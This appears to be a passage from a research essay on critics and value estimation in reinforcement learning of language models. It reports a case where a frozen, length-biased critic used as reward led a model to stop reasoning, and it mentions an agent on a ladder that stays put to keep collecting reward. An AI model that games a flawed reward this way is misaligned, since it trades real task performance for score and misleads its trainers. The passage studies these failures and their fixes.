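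These critics also learn in different ways. According to *Start Classifying* (2026), a PPO critic typically learns from bootstrapped targets. Venkatraman and colleagues instead train their critic to predict the final reward from every point in an answer. If a subgoal stops leading to reward, one failure then lowers the estimates for every step that led to it, whereas bootstrapping passes the correction back one step at a time.

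A model without a critic may still contain information about value. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) recovers such information from the internal states of the model being trained. Researchers could try to recover it separately for each reward term. However, an estimate of future reward extracted from the policy would leave out the route to that reward, just as a critic's estimate does. Finding the information inside a model also does not prove that the model acts on it.

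Li and colleagues provide a clear example of misplaced value spreading from one part of a system to another. They trained a critic to predict whether a language model's solutions to mathematics problems would be correct, froze it, and used its estimate as the reward for further training. Among answers to the same problem that were equally right or wrong, the critic tended to give longer ones lower scores (a correlation of −0.43). With the raw score as the reward, the language model "simply stops reasoning".

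The critic's bias had introduced an error into the reward, and training on that reward had passed the bias to the policy. Training could not correct the critic because its weights were frozen. The researchers fixed this by adjusting the score for length and converting it to pass or fail, so that raising a passing score earned no extra reward. With these changes, the model performed as well as one trained on the true results.

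The method also deliberately treats value as reward. If an answer reaches the length limit before it is finished, the method uses the critic's forecast of success as the answer's reward. With about half of the training answers cut off, the model scored higher than one trained on the true results under the same limit, although Marklund and colleagues' example suggests that treating value as reward could be disastrous. A likely reason is that each answer receives its reward only once, whereas the agent on the ladder could stay where it was and keep collecting reward.
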